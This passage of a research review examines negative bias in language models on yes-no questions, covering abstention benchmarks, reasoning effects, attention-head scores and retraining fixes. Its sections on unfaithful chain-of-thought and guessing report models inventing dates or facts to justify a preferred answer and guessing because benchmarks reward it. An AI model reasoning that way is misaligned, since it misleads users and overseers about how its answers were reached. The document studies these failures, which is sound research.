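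Models may also choose an "unknown" option for reasons that have little to do with ignorance. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave models logic problems in which the premises in the prompt were enough to determine whether a conclusion was true or false, so "unknown" was never the correct answer. When they added it as an option, three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) chose it for 34.5% of the problems on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding the option to ordinary multiple-choice questions with four answers made little difference.

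Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with random words such as "Triangular" and "Cerulean", and the models picked these almost as often. When the researchers removed the extra option and reran the problems on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They conclude that models imitate the surface pattern of abstaining and that the extra option triggers it.

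Their results leave more room for real uncertainty than this suggests. In one of the replies they print, the model says it can't determine the truth value and picks "Cerulean" as a "placeholder for uncertainty". That model wanted a way to express doubt and used the only one it had. And an accuracy of 66% is what you would get from a model that can solve about a third of the problems and guesses the others:

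$$0.32 + \frac{1 - 0.32}{2} = 0.66$$

So perhaps a third of the abstentions were unnecessary. Abstentions were also more common on harder problems, as one would expect if doubt plays a part.

In the 2025 results, then, some of the withdrawn "no" answers would have gone to any third option. Song and colleagues didn't test a meaningless one, but their known items, which a model had shown it could answer, give a rough idea of the size of the effect. On those items, GPT-4o withdrew 7% of its correct "no" answers and Qwen withdrew 60%. Most of GPT-4o's withdrawals on absent items therefore probably reflect a lack of knowledge, but it is much harder to tell whether most of Qwen's do.

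### Why a model may guess

A model may still guess when it is allowed to abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess because tests reward it. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. The advantage is especially large on yes-no questions, because a model that knows nothing still averages half a point per question on a balanced test. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial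 credit. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests would end up with models that guess.

They propose telling the model in the prompt how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty to match. With a threshold $t$, a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, and "I don't know" still earns zero. Answering is then worthwhile only when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p > t$$

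With a threshold of 0.5, the penalty is one point, and a model with no idea about a yes-no question neither gains nor loses points on average by guessing. The threshold must be higher to make "I don't know" clearly the better reply. At 0.75, the penalty is three points, and a blind guess loses one point on average.

This argument could explain why Mistral kept most of its "no" answers on absent items even though it was free to withdraw them. It can't explain why any model guesses "no" rather than "yes", since either guess would score equally well on a balanced test. It also doesn't fit Qwen, which abstained at almost every opportunity. Kalai and colleagues also point out that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model that finds nothing useful still does better by guessing. That may be relevant to the errors that remain when the text is in the prompt, although Song and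 colleagues' models had no score to maximise during the test and would have had to learn to guess in training.

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to make a model answer. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) try to find the month when a model's knowledge of financial facts ends. Their main test requires the model to choose one of four answers, and they allow it to abstain only in a supplementary analysis. If the main test allowed abstention, a model that often abstained might seem to know less than one that guessed.

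### How often models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is probably the largest test of abstention so far. It tests 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets that a model shouldn't answer outright. In one example, a user says that a vet prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions contain a false assumption, depend on personal opinion, or concern something nobody knows.

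The main measure is the share of these questions on which the model abstains, which includes any reply that admits uncertainty or points out the problem. The share ranged from nearly 100% on a set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters did about equally well on average. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised the share without making the models much more likely to abstain wrongly.

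Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models with a strong negative bias in the 2025 study, judged whether each reply was an abstention by answering "yes" or "no". If it was biased towards "no" in this task as well, the benchmark would understate how often models abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues compared its judgements with human ones on a sample of replies and found that it was right 88% of the time. That figure doesn't show how many of the errors were incorrect "no" answers, so one can't tell whether the bias affected the scores.

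Differences in set-up probably explain why these results differ from those of Ling and colleagues, whose models abstained too much. Ling and colleagues listed "Unknown" next to "True" and "False", while most of the *AbstentionBench* questions are open and don't offer abstaining as an option. Song and colleagues' test is closer to Ling and colleagues', since the prompt names "Unanswerable" as a permitted reply. Its high rates of withdrawal are therefore a poor guide to what the same models would do if a user just asked a question.

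Most of the *AbstentionBench* questions also have no proper answer for anyone, whereas absent items have answers that the model lacks. But *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about concepts that don't exist, reports that a model's behaviour on these is a reliable proxy for its behaviour on rare concepts that do.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of thought before answering, can be worse than ordinary models at noticing that a question has no answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which developers had made them, and found that abstention was 24% lower on average, even in mathematics and science. Giving one of the reasoning models more tokens to think, up to about 4,000, made its answers more accurate but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

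Newer models show a similar pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning and ordinary versions of six models, including Qwen3-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B. The ordinary versions were generally better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were much weaker at abstaining relative to answering. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), six models judged from a photograph of the scene whether a robot could carry out an instruction. They abstained in 41.3% of cases where the object was missing, but in only 2.6% of cases where the instruction could refer to several objects. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort setting reduced abstention.

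None of these benchmarks measures whether a model that fails to abstain answers "yes" or "no". But they do suggest that models are often uncertain and leave that uncertainty out of their answers. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models expressed more uncertainty in their reasoning than in their final answers, which were still definite. Sometimes the models made up the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved, but often fail to say so.

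## When the model reasons before it answers

If a model answers "no" because it can't recall the relevant fact, letting it reason first should help, especially with a two-step question like the one about *Hotel By The Hour*. Reasoning can help even when a question needs only one fact. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning lets models reach correct answers they could hardly reach otherwise, although inventing a fact while reasoning makes a wrong final answer more likely.

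Song and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting instead raised the NBS in most cases, and concluded that reasoning amplifies negative bias. In their results without an "I don't know" option, the NBS rose in 22 of 24 comparisons, though a few of the increases were tiny. But the NBS measures the difference between two tendencies, so it can rise even when the model doesn't answer "no" more often.

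### Two ways for the score to rise

The table covers absent items without any supporting text. Each cell gives the result without reasoning, then with it, averaged over the seven datasets.

| Model | Lean, option format | Lean, yes-no format | NBS | F1, option format | F1, yes-no format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.154 → −0.218 | 0.546 → 0.541 | 0.35 → 0.38 | 0.638 → 0.600 | 0.508 → 0.507 |
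| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.264 → −0.030 | 0.830 → 0.793 | 0.28 → 0.41 | 0.568 → 0.606 | 0.427 → 0.436 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.130 → 0.174 | 0.055 → 0.332 | −0.04 → 0.08 | 0.578 → 0.578 | 0.549 → 0.539 |
| GPT-4o | −0.156 → −0.052 | 0.271 → 0.419 | 0.21 → 0.24 | 0.674 → 0.679 | 0.582 → 0.578 |

GPT-4o and Mistral said "no" more often after reasoning. GPT-4o's share of "no" answers rose from about 64% to 71%, and Mistral's from 53% to 67%. Qwen's share fell slightly, from 91% to 90%, and Llama's stayed at 77%. The NBS of Qwen and Llama rose because they chose the option meaning "no" less often. Someone who used Qwen to check claims would see about as many "no" answers as before, even though its NBS rose the most of the four.

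The models differ in the same way on other items. In the yes-no format, reasoning made GPT-4o and Mistral lean further towards "no" on known, wrongly known and absent items, both with and without a supporting text. It reduced Qwen's lean in all six comparisons. Llama's lean increased in three and decreased in the other three.

The NBS leaves out most of the change in GPT-4o. The model's lean on absent items rose by 0.15 in the yes-no format and by 0.10 in the option format, and the subtraction removes the shared part. So about two-thirds of the increase doesn't depend on writing "no". Reasoning seems to have made GPT-4o more likely to judge claims false, or at least to have offset some of its earlier preference for the options meaning "yes". Only about a sixth of Mistral's increase appears in the option format, which fits a format-level bias much better.

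Qwen's result is also good evidence for a format-level bias, though not for amplification. When it could reason, Qwen chose almost evenly between the two options on absent items, but still answered "no" nine times out of ten in the yes-no format. The word "no" may not fully explain this difference, because the option format also shows the model the claim's denial.

### Reasoning where the answer is within reach

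Reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy on absent items. GPT-4o and Mistral mostly made fewer errors on false claims and more on true ones. Judging by their leans and F1 scores, GPT-4o accepted about 45% of the true claims before reasoning and 40% after, and Mistral went from just over half to about 40%.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because Song and colleagues had let the models reason when they sorted the questions, so most absent items are questions on which reasoning had already failed. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which tests models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, finds that reasoning recovers 40–65% of the facts a model has stored but can't recall directly, but only 5–15% of the facts it hasn't stored. If absent items mostly concern facts the models hadn't stored, reasoning could recover little.

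The known items are a fairer test because each model had already reasoned its way to the right answer on them. If Qwen leaned towards "no" on these items mainly because it had to reply at once, reasoning first should have removed most of the lean. It reduced the lean only from 0.335 to 0.303 and raised yes-no F1 only from 0.728 to 0.741. Llama and Mistral gained about as little. Having to answer without reasoning therefore can't be the main reason these models wrongly say "no" to things they can otherwise work out.

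In the option format, the three small models gained much more on known items, between 0.05 and 0.07 in F1. Part of that gain comes from the study's design, because on the yes-no datasets the option format with reasoning is nearly the same as the question used to sort the items.

GPT-4o did improve in the yes-no format on known items, from 0.863 to 0.907. Reasoning helped it more in rejecting false claims than in confirming true ones. Its wrong "yes" answers fell from about 14% of the false claims to 7%, while its wrong "no" answers fell from about 14% of the true claims to 12%.

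### A doubt that turns into "no"

One published example suggests why. The question, from MuSiQue, is whether the author of *Elizabeth and After* attended the University of Toronto, and the correct answer is "yes". GPT-4o said "Yes" when it had to reply immediately. It had also answered the open version correctly, so it had the knowledge to answer.

With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o first writes that it needs the author's name and education. It correctly names the author as Matt Cohen, then writes that there is "no widely available information" indicating that he attended the University of Toronto, and answers "No".

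Nothing in the printed reasoning counts against the claim. GPT-4o doesn't name another university, and it makes no mistake about who wrote the book. But it applies a stricter standard than it did to the open question, where it only had to give the most likely university and "Toronto" was good enough. Here it looks for documentation and answers "no" because it doesn't find any. This is the lack-of-knowledge inference again, and it is weak here because someone can easily have heard of a novelist without knowing where he studied.

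Song and colleagues read the example similarly. They suggest that the model's confidence in what it knows entered its reasoning and led it toward the wrong decision. If that happens often, it would explain why GPT-4o's lean also rose in the option format, because writing that there is no evidence for a claim also supports choosing the option that denies it. But this is one trace, picked to illustrate a failure, and they don't report how many wrong "no" answers followed reasoning of this kind, though they could have counted them.

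Adding reasoning undid part of what the "I don't know" option had achieved, even though "Unanswerable" is a better summary of that reasoning than "No". The yes-no lean on absent items rose from −0.002 to 0.134 for GPT-4o, from 0.053 to 0.160 for Llama and from −0.133 to 0.139 for Mistral, whose lean was then higher than with neither reasoning nor the option. The models probably answered "no" in some cases where their doubts could have led them to answer "Unanswerable". That would fit the finding that reasoning models abstain less, but Song and colleagues don't give separate rates of withdrawal for the prompts with reasoning.

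Qwen again differed from the other models. Its lean stayed near zero on absent items (−0.047) but moved from −0.249 to −0.370 on known items, presumably because it withdrew even more of its correct "no" answers.

Among the questions the models answered, the combination gave all four models a higher F1 on absent items in the option format than the "I don't know" option alone, by 0.05 to 0.09. In the yes-no format, F1 was unchanged for Mistral and lower for the other three.

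### Arguments for an answer already favoured

Reasoning might also raise the share of "no" answers if it only supplies arguments for a "no" that the model favoured before it started writing. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for this kind of reasoning with pairs of questions that reverse a comparison, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. One answer must be "yes" and the other "no".

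They made 4,834 such pairs about places, people, books, films and newspaper articles, leaving out famous names to keep the questions hard. An automatic filter removed pairs in which both questions could reasonably have the same answer, and a manual check suggests that about 2% of the remaining pairs were ambiguous. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning before each answer.

A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to all questions of the same type, such as "released later than" for films, had to lean at least 5% towards "yes" or "no". And the model had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean.

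| Developer | Share of pairs that were unfaithful |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini: 13.49%; ChatGPT-4o: 0.49%; GPT-4o: 0.37% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 7.42%; Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 1.84%; Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2: 0.45%; Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking: 0.25%; with up to 1,024: 0.04% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 6.54%; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 2.17%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.14% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 32B: 4.50% |
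| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B without instruction training: 3.25%; Llama 3.3 70B: 2.09% |
| DeepSeek | V3: 1.23%; R1: 0.37% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a clear example of a double "no" on questions about the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, the model compared latitudes and correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered "no" in 126 of 200, often reasoning that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Its reasoning did not include this objection on the first question, where the latitudes supported "no".

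Models also reasoned their way to "yes" on both of two contradictory questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking, answered in 25 out of 25 attempts that the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and in 23 out of 25 that *Puratchikkaaran* came out later than *Taal*. It always dated *Taal* to 1999 and changed the date of the other film to fit a "yes". Without extended thinking, the same model answered that it didn't have the release date of *Puratchikkaaran*. With extended thinking, it gave dates for that film ranging from 1987 to 2013 in five attempts. On Song and colleagues' account, a missing fact like this should lead to "no", but the model usually answered "yes" when it used extended thinking.

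So the study isn't evidence of a general preference for "no". In Arcuschin and colleagues' charts for Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini, the models lean towards "yes" on some types of question and towards "no" on others, and the paper's rates of unfaithfulness don't separate the two directions. All the answers in the study also came after reasoning, so it's unclear whether the same models would have been more consistent without it.

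The scoring would also have missed many "no" answers that come from ignorance, because the model that sorted the replies had instructions to label "NO, I cannot verify" as "unknown". GPT-4o's answer about Matt Cohen might also have been labeled "unknown". This may help explain why only 0.37% of GPT-4o's pairs were unfaithful, even though the same August 2024 release answered "no" to about 71% of Song and colleagues' absent items after reasoning. The strict conditions and the different questions probably matter as well.

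It is harder to establish whether the models decided first and argued afterwards. Reversing a question may change which facts a model recalls, in which case the facts would produce the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues point to pairs in which the model cited the same facts but switched its argument, as Gemini did. In the typical model with enough cases to judge, these made up 18% of the unfaithful pairs. In 52%, the facts changed but the argument didn't, so differences in recall could explain those pairs.

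Other evidence comes from probes, simple statistical models trained to predict from Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity how often it would answer "yes" to a given type of question. The best probe used activity from before the reasoning began and accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in that rate between types.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) did something similar for individual answers. It tested five small models on tasks such as deciding whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, a probe applied just before the reasoning ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case at least 96% of the time on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, logical deduction, where reasoning helps more, it did so 78% of the time.

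A model may work out an easy question correctly before it writes anything, so an answer that can be read in advance isn't necessarily biased. But when Cox and colleagues pushed the models' internal activity towards the other answer, the models often changed their answers and sometimes made up facts to fit, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. A preference for "no" that exists before the reasoning starts could shape it in the same way.

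That could explain why Qwen still said "no" so often after reasoning, but not why GPT-4o and Mistral said it more often than before. For those two, the reasoning itself must have changed some answers. Cox and colleagues' results allow for this too. When they replaced a correct chain of reasoning about anachronisms with one containing a mistake, every model changed its answer more than half the time. Reasoning may have the most influence where a model has little relevant knowledge, and GPT-4o's and Mistral's leans toward "no" did rise most on absent items. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) similarly finds that models mostly keep their original answer when their initial belief is strong.

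### Models trained to reason

The four models in the 2025 study reasoned because the prompt told them to, so their results may not carry over to models trained to reason. Such training mostly uses problems in areas like mathematics and coding. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that this training doesn't teach models to reason as well as they can when recalling a fact.

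Arcuschin and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging. DeepSeek-R1 was unfaithful on fewer pairs than the ordinary model V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unfaithful on fewer with thinking than without. But Claude's rate with 1,024 thinking tokens was very low partly because it sometimes didn't take a side. For 27% of the questions, at least one of its ten replies gave no clear answer. With 64,000 tokens this fell to 6.5%, and the model sometimes invented reasons to say "yes" or "no" instead.

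No published study appears to have sorted factual yes-no questions by what the model knows and then asked them with trained reasoning switched on and off. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) comes closest. It used about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, each worded as five requests ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. Another model judged whether each reply agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral.

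The table shows their accuracy figures with little or no reasoning, then with more, and the lean that follows from them.

| Model | Accuracy, true claims | Accuracy, false claims | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64.2% → 75.1% | 45.1% → 58.1% | −0.19 → −0.17 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 76.8% → 69.8% | 54.7% → 67.2% | −0.22 → −0.03 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 80.0% → 77.3% | 59.7% → 66.3% | −0.20 → −0.11 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 74.3% → 74.1% | 63.3% → 68.3% | −0.11 → −0.06 |
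| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.4% → 82.8% | 71.6% → 73.2% | 0.01 → −0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.2% → 86.2% | 68.6% → 73.7% | −0.19 → −0.13 |

Nearly all the leans are negative, meaning that the models were better at confirming true claims than at rejecting false ones. Most of the requests were worded as if the claim were true, and some were requests to argue for it, so these leans don't show that newer models have lost their negative bias. How reasoning changed the lean is more informative than the lean itself. Reasoning moved five of the six models away from agreement, mostly by helping them reject false claims, and moved Gemini 2.5 Flash toward it. Of the five, only Qwen 3 8B clearly got worse on true claims, with its accuracy on them falling by 7 points.

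Doubt in the reasoning didn't reliably lead to disagreement either. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B supported a user's false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty while reasoning. GPT-4o's doubt about Matt Cohen ended in a "no" because it was answering a bare yes-no question. When a request presupposes the claim, similar doubt can end in agreement, so how reasoning affects a model's lean toward "yes" or "no" probably depends a good deal on the answer the prompt invites. Huang finds that asking newer models to reason about moral yes-no questions also changes the form of their bias without removing it.

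## Attention to the word "no" and attempts to correct the bias

A model may favour "no" before it starts to reason. Yu and colleagues looked for the source of this preference in the model's attention heads and tried to remove the preference by retraining a few of them.

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads. An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. It gives every token so far a weight, and these weights add up to 1. The head's query parameters turn the current token into a list of numbers, and its key parameters do the same for every token so far. The more closely a token's key list matches the query list, the larger its weight. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total.

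### The negative attention score

Yu and colleagues began each prompt with an instruction to answer "Yes or No", followed by the question. They reasoned that a model tends to give whichever of these two words gets more attention. Their negative attention score (NAS) measures this for each head:

$$\text{NAS} = \sum_i \left(A_{i,\text{Yes}} + A_{i,\text{No}}\right)\,\log\frac{A_{i,\text{No}}}{A_{i,\text{Yes}}}$$

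Here $A_{i,\text{Yes}}$ and $A_{i,\text{No}}$ are the head's attention weights from position $i$ to the "Yes" and "No" in the instruction. The sum covers every position after the instruction.

Suppose a head gives "No" a weight of 0.30 and "Yes" a weight of 0.10 at one position. The total is 0.40 and the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 1.10, so this position adds their product, 0.44, to the head's score. With the weights swapped, it would subtract 0.44. With weights of 0.03 and 0.01, it would add only 0.04, because the head would mostly be attending to other tokens. The model's score is the sum of the scores of all its heads.

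"No" comes after "Yes" in this instruction and in the two alternatives Yu and colleagues tried, so a high score could also come from a preference for the later option.

### What the score correlates with

Yu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-1.1-7B and Qwen2-7B. On MuSiQue, all four had high precision (0.84 to 0.88) and low recall (0.42 to 0.56), as one would expect from a model that rarely says "yes". But on two sets of mathematics problems, Gemma accepted more than 80% of the true claims with a precision of only about 0.55, so it must have accepted most of the false claims too.

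To see whether the score was related to the bias, Yu and colleagues compared each model's total score with its confidence in "no" on 1,500 questions from three datasets. The Pearson correlation was 0.36 for Mistral, 0.48 for Qwen, 0.53 for Llama and 0.63 for Gemma. The two measures therefore share between 13% and 40% of their variation (the square of the correlation). When they also took confidence in "yes" into account, the relationship was no longer statistically significant for Llama.

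They also listed the 100 highest-scoring heads for each dataset and found that 74% to 80% of them overlapped. Two random sets of 100 heads from a model with 1,024 would share about ten. This is good evidence that certain heads consistently attend more to "No" than to "Yes". But the instruction was the same throughout, so the overlap doesn't show whether those heads affect the answer.

A correlation can't settle that either. If earlier layers have already moved the model towards "no", later heads may attend to the word as a result. Differences between datasets could also produce part of the correlation. Qwen had both its highest score and its lowest recall on AR-LSAT, a set of logic problems from a law school admission test. This would contribute to a correlation across the three datasets even if score and recall were unrelated within each one.

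*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) gives an example of how misleading such a correlation can be. The paper examines a method that scores attention heads by their supposed contribution to social bias. In Qwen2.5-7B, these scores had a correlation of −0.95 with scores based only on response length, so the method seemed to have found heads that respond to length. Alam then had the model answer the same questions under prompts that asked for short or long replies. Among the short replies, length explained only 1% of the variation in the score, while the choice of prompt explained 64% of the variation overall.

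Researchers can test whether attention causes a bias by changing the attention and seeing how the answers change. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, did this for the opposite bias, toward "yes", in LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model that takes images and text. On three benchmarks, the model answered "yes" more than 90% of the time, although "yes" was correct only about half the time. When they moved attention in the last eight layers from the tokens before the image to the image and the question, the surplus of "yes" answers shrank substantially. Removing that attention without moving it elsewhere had almost no effect. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) similarly finds that switching off some attention modules largely corrects mistakes such as calling a bird an animal that cannot fly.

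### Retraining a few heads

Yu and colleagues also intervened, but they used further training instead of changing the attention weights directly. Their method, negative attention score alignment (NASA), works as follows:

1. Ask the model open questions from HotpotQA without any supporting text, and keep those it answers correctly.
2. Turn these into yes-no questions by adding the correct answer, so that the right reply is always "yes".
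3. Keep the items to which the model wrongly answers "no" as training material.
4. Choose up to 30 heads that consistently have high scores on these questions.
5. Starting with the highest-scoring head, train only its query and key parameters, with "Yes" as the target answer.
6. Stop training a head when its score falls below 0.5, or when either its score or the model's total stops falling. Undo the changes if either score has ended up higher than before.
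7. Stop the whole process once the model's score on a held-out set of wrongly denied items falls below the lowest score on any item it had correctly answered "yes".

The last rule is meant to keep the model from becoming biased towards "yes". But all the rules depend on attention scores and all the items are true claims, so the procedure doesn't check whether the model has also started to accept false ones.

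Recall rose in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, and precision fell in 19. Accuracy rose in 14 and fell in 6. After tuning, the models did about as well as before on ordinary open questions.

### One default replaces another

A rise in recall is only useful if the model doesn't accept false claims just as readily. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates these two possibilities. If a model accepts a share $H$ of the true claims and a share $F$ of the false ones, its sensitivity and its criterion, in the form that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses, are

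$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H) + z(F)\right)$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Sensitivity ($d'$) measures how well the model tells true claims from false ones, and is zero if it can't. The criterion ($c$) measures how much evidence it needs to say "yes", and is positive if the model leans towards "no".

The table shows results before and after tuning. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems and MATH of harder mathematics. In both, the model classifies a proposed answer as correct or incorrect. The shares of false claims and the sensitivities are calculated from the published precision and recall. The table omits Gemma and Qwen because their published figures are inconsistent, presumably because many of their replies were neither "yes" nor "no".

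| Model and test | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MuSiQue | 56% → 68% | 9% → 16% | 72.0% → 75.7% | 1.47 → 1.49 |
| Mistral, MuSiQue | 42% → 59% | 7% → 15% | 64.9% → 70.7% | 1.23 → 1.29 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 34% → 84% | 24% → 74% | 53.7% → 54.5% | 0.29 → 0.34 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 16% → 78% | 15% → 76% | 50.1% → 51.2% | 0.05 → 0.09 |
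| Llama, MATH | 53% → 87% | 37% → 76% | 56.3% → 54.9% | 0.40 → 0.43 |
| Mistral, MATH | 14% → 69% | 12% → 63% | 50.4% → 52.6% | 0.07 → 0.16 |

The GSM8K test has 1,001 true claims and 999 false ones. Mistral answered "yes" to about 16% before tuning and 77% afterwards, so its strong bias towards "no" became a strong bias towards "yes". Its accuracy stayed close to chance. On MATH, tuning turned Llama's fairly small bias into a large one towards "yes" and slightly reduced its accuracy.

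F1 rose in all 20 cases, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that the models had become better at reasoning. But a model can also raise its F1 for "yes" answers by saying "yes" more often. A model that accepts every claim on a balanced test has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.667. After tuning, the four models had F1 scores between 0.592 and 0.677 on the two mathematics tests.

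Tuning did help on MuSiQue. Mistral accepted about 215 more true claims and only about 87 more false ones. Its sensitivity, or ability to tell true claims from false ones, barely changed. Tuning helped because Mistral had previously required too much evidence to answer "yes".

The results probably differed because the models could work out more of the answers on MuSiQue than on GSM8K. When Mistral had to give a short answer to the original questions, it got 41.5% right on MuSiQue but only 12.6% on GSM8K. The MuSiQue figure is much higher than the models' results without supporting text in the 2025 study, so the prompt probably included the text. On GSM8K, Mistral mostly couldn't solve the problem in one step, and changing how often it said "yes" couldn't make up for that.

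Yu and colleagues argue that their method changes a wrong "no" most often when the model knows the answer, and so doesn't simply push every answer towards "yes". This is true for Llama on MuSiQue. Among questions it had answered correctly in open form, tuning changed between 36% and 39% of its wrong "no" answers and only about 6% of its correct ones. But on GSM8K, tuning changed 82% of Mistral's wrong "no" answers and 78% of its correct ones, even on problems it had solved with high confidence.

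On MuSiQue questions that Llama had called unanswerable, tuning changed only 14% to 20% of the wrong "no" answers. The correction was therefore least effective on the kind of question where Song and colleagues found the strongest bias.

Putting solved examples in the prompt may be a simpler way to get a similar effect, since it requires no training. When Yu and colleagues included four, the untuned Mistral accepted 76% of the true claims on GSM8K. Its precision implies an accuracy of about 57%, higher than the tuned model reached without examples, though it still said "yes" too often.

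### Does the score cause the bias?

Tuning changed the answers, so the query and key parameters of the chosen heads can affect how often a model answers "no". This is stronger evidence than the correlation, but it doesn't show that attention to the word "No" was the cause. Yu and colleagues trained the model to produce "Yes", and the score may have fallen as a side effect.

Their own control experiment, which repeated the training with randomly chosen heads, makes this a serious possibility. Mistral's score rose to between 7 and 11 times its original value on all five datasets, which should have meant many more "no" answers, but its recall rose. On GSM8K, the score went from 115.5 to 1,055 and recall from 0.163 to 0.287. For Llama, tuning random heads made the score strongly negative on every dataset, yet recall fell on three of the five.

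Yu and colleagues take these large swings as evidence that choosing the right heads matters. The heads they chose produced higher recall than the random ones. But the swings also suggest that the total score can change greatly without the expected effect on the answers.

The same happened in another experiment, in which they trained only the query parameters. On AR-LSAT, the two tuned versions of Qwen scored almost the same (207 and 204), but one accepted 18% of the true claims and the other 57%.

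The single comparison with random heads is also limited, because results can vary widely from one random set to another. In Alam's study, switching off random heads from the same layers gave unfairness rates from 0.641 to 1.000, depending on the heads chosen. A fair test would compare the high-scoring heads with many random sets.

When Yu and colleagues trained Llama on "Yes" and "No", F1 for the positive answer also rose in tests with "True" and "False" and with "Correct" and "Wrong". The tuning therefore changed something that was not specific to the word "no", so these heads may not be responding to the word itself. The change could be in the tendency to reject a claim, or in a preference for the option that comes second.

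### The score when knowledge is missing

Song and colleagues measured attention again in the 2025 study, using the same three groups of questions. They divided the model's score by the number of tokens to make prompts of different lengths easier to compare.

If missing knowledge led to "no" through these heads, the score should be highest on absent items. Qwen's score fits this pattern, rising from 0.69 on known items to 0.82 on wrongly known ones and 0.98 on absent ones. Llama's score is almost flat, falling slightly from 5.88 to 5.74 and 5.71, even though its lean towards "no" rises from 0.10 to 0.55 across the same groups. So the attention score does not explain why Llama answers "no" more often when the knowledge is missing.

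Song and colleagues conclude that the attention results agree with their other findings, partly because supplying a text lowered both the attention score and the Negative Bias Score. But averaging over tokens could by itself lower the attention score. Suppose a prompt of 50 tokens has a total score of 300, or 6 per token. A passage then adds 400 tokens that mostly attend to one another and contribute only another 200. The total rises to 500, but the score per token falls to about 1.1.

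Supplying the text reduced Mistral's score per token on known items from 1.95 to 0.15. But its lean in the yes-no format rose from −0.150 to −0.102, so it answered "no" slightly more often.

Written reasoning also adds tokens, and it lowered the score for all three models. However, it made Mistral say "no" more often and barely changed Llama's answers on absent items. Song and colleagues compare reasoning with supplied text, and the score is higher with reasoning, but by that measure reasoning should still have reduced the bias compared with using neither. Attention at the last position, where the model produces its answer, would be a more useful measure because it wouldn't be averaged over the extra tokens.

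### Adjusting the probabilities

A bias can also be corrected without finding its source. Bhatt and Ivanova adjust the model's output with a method called RBCorr. They take a small calibration set of questions with known answers, half "yes" and half "no", and calculate the average log-probability the model gives each answer. For every new question, they subtract each answer's average from its log-probability and choose the answer with the higher result.

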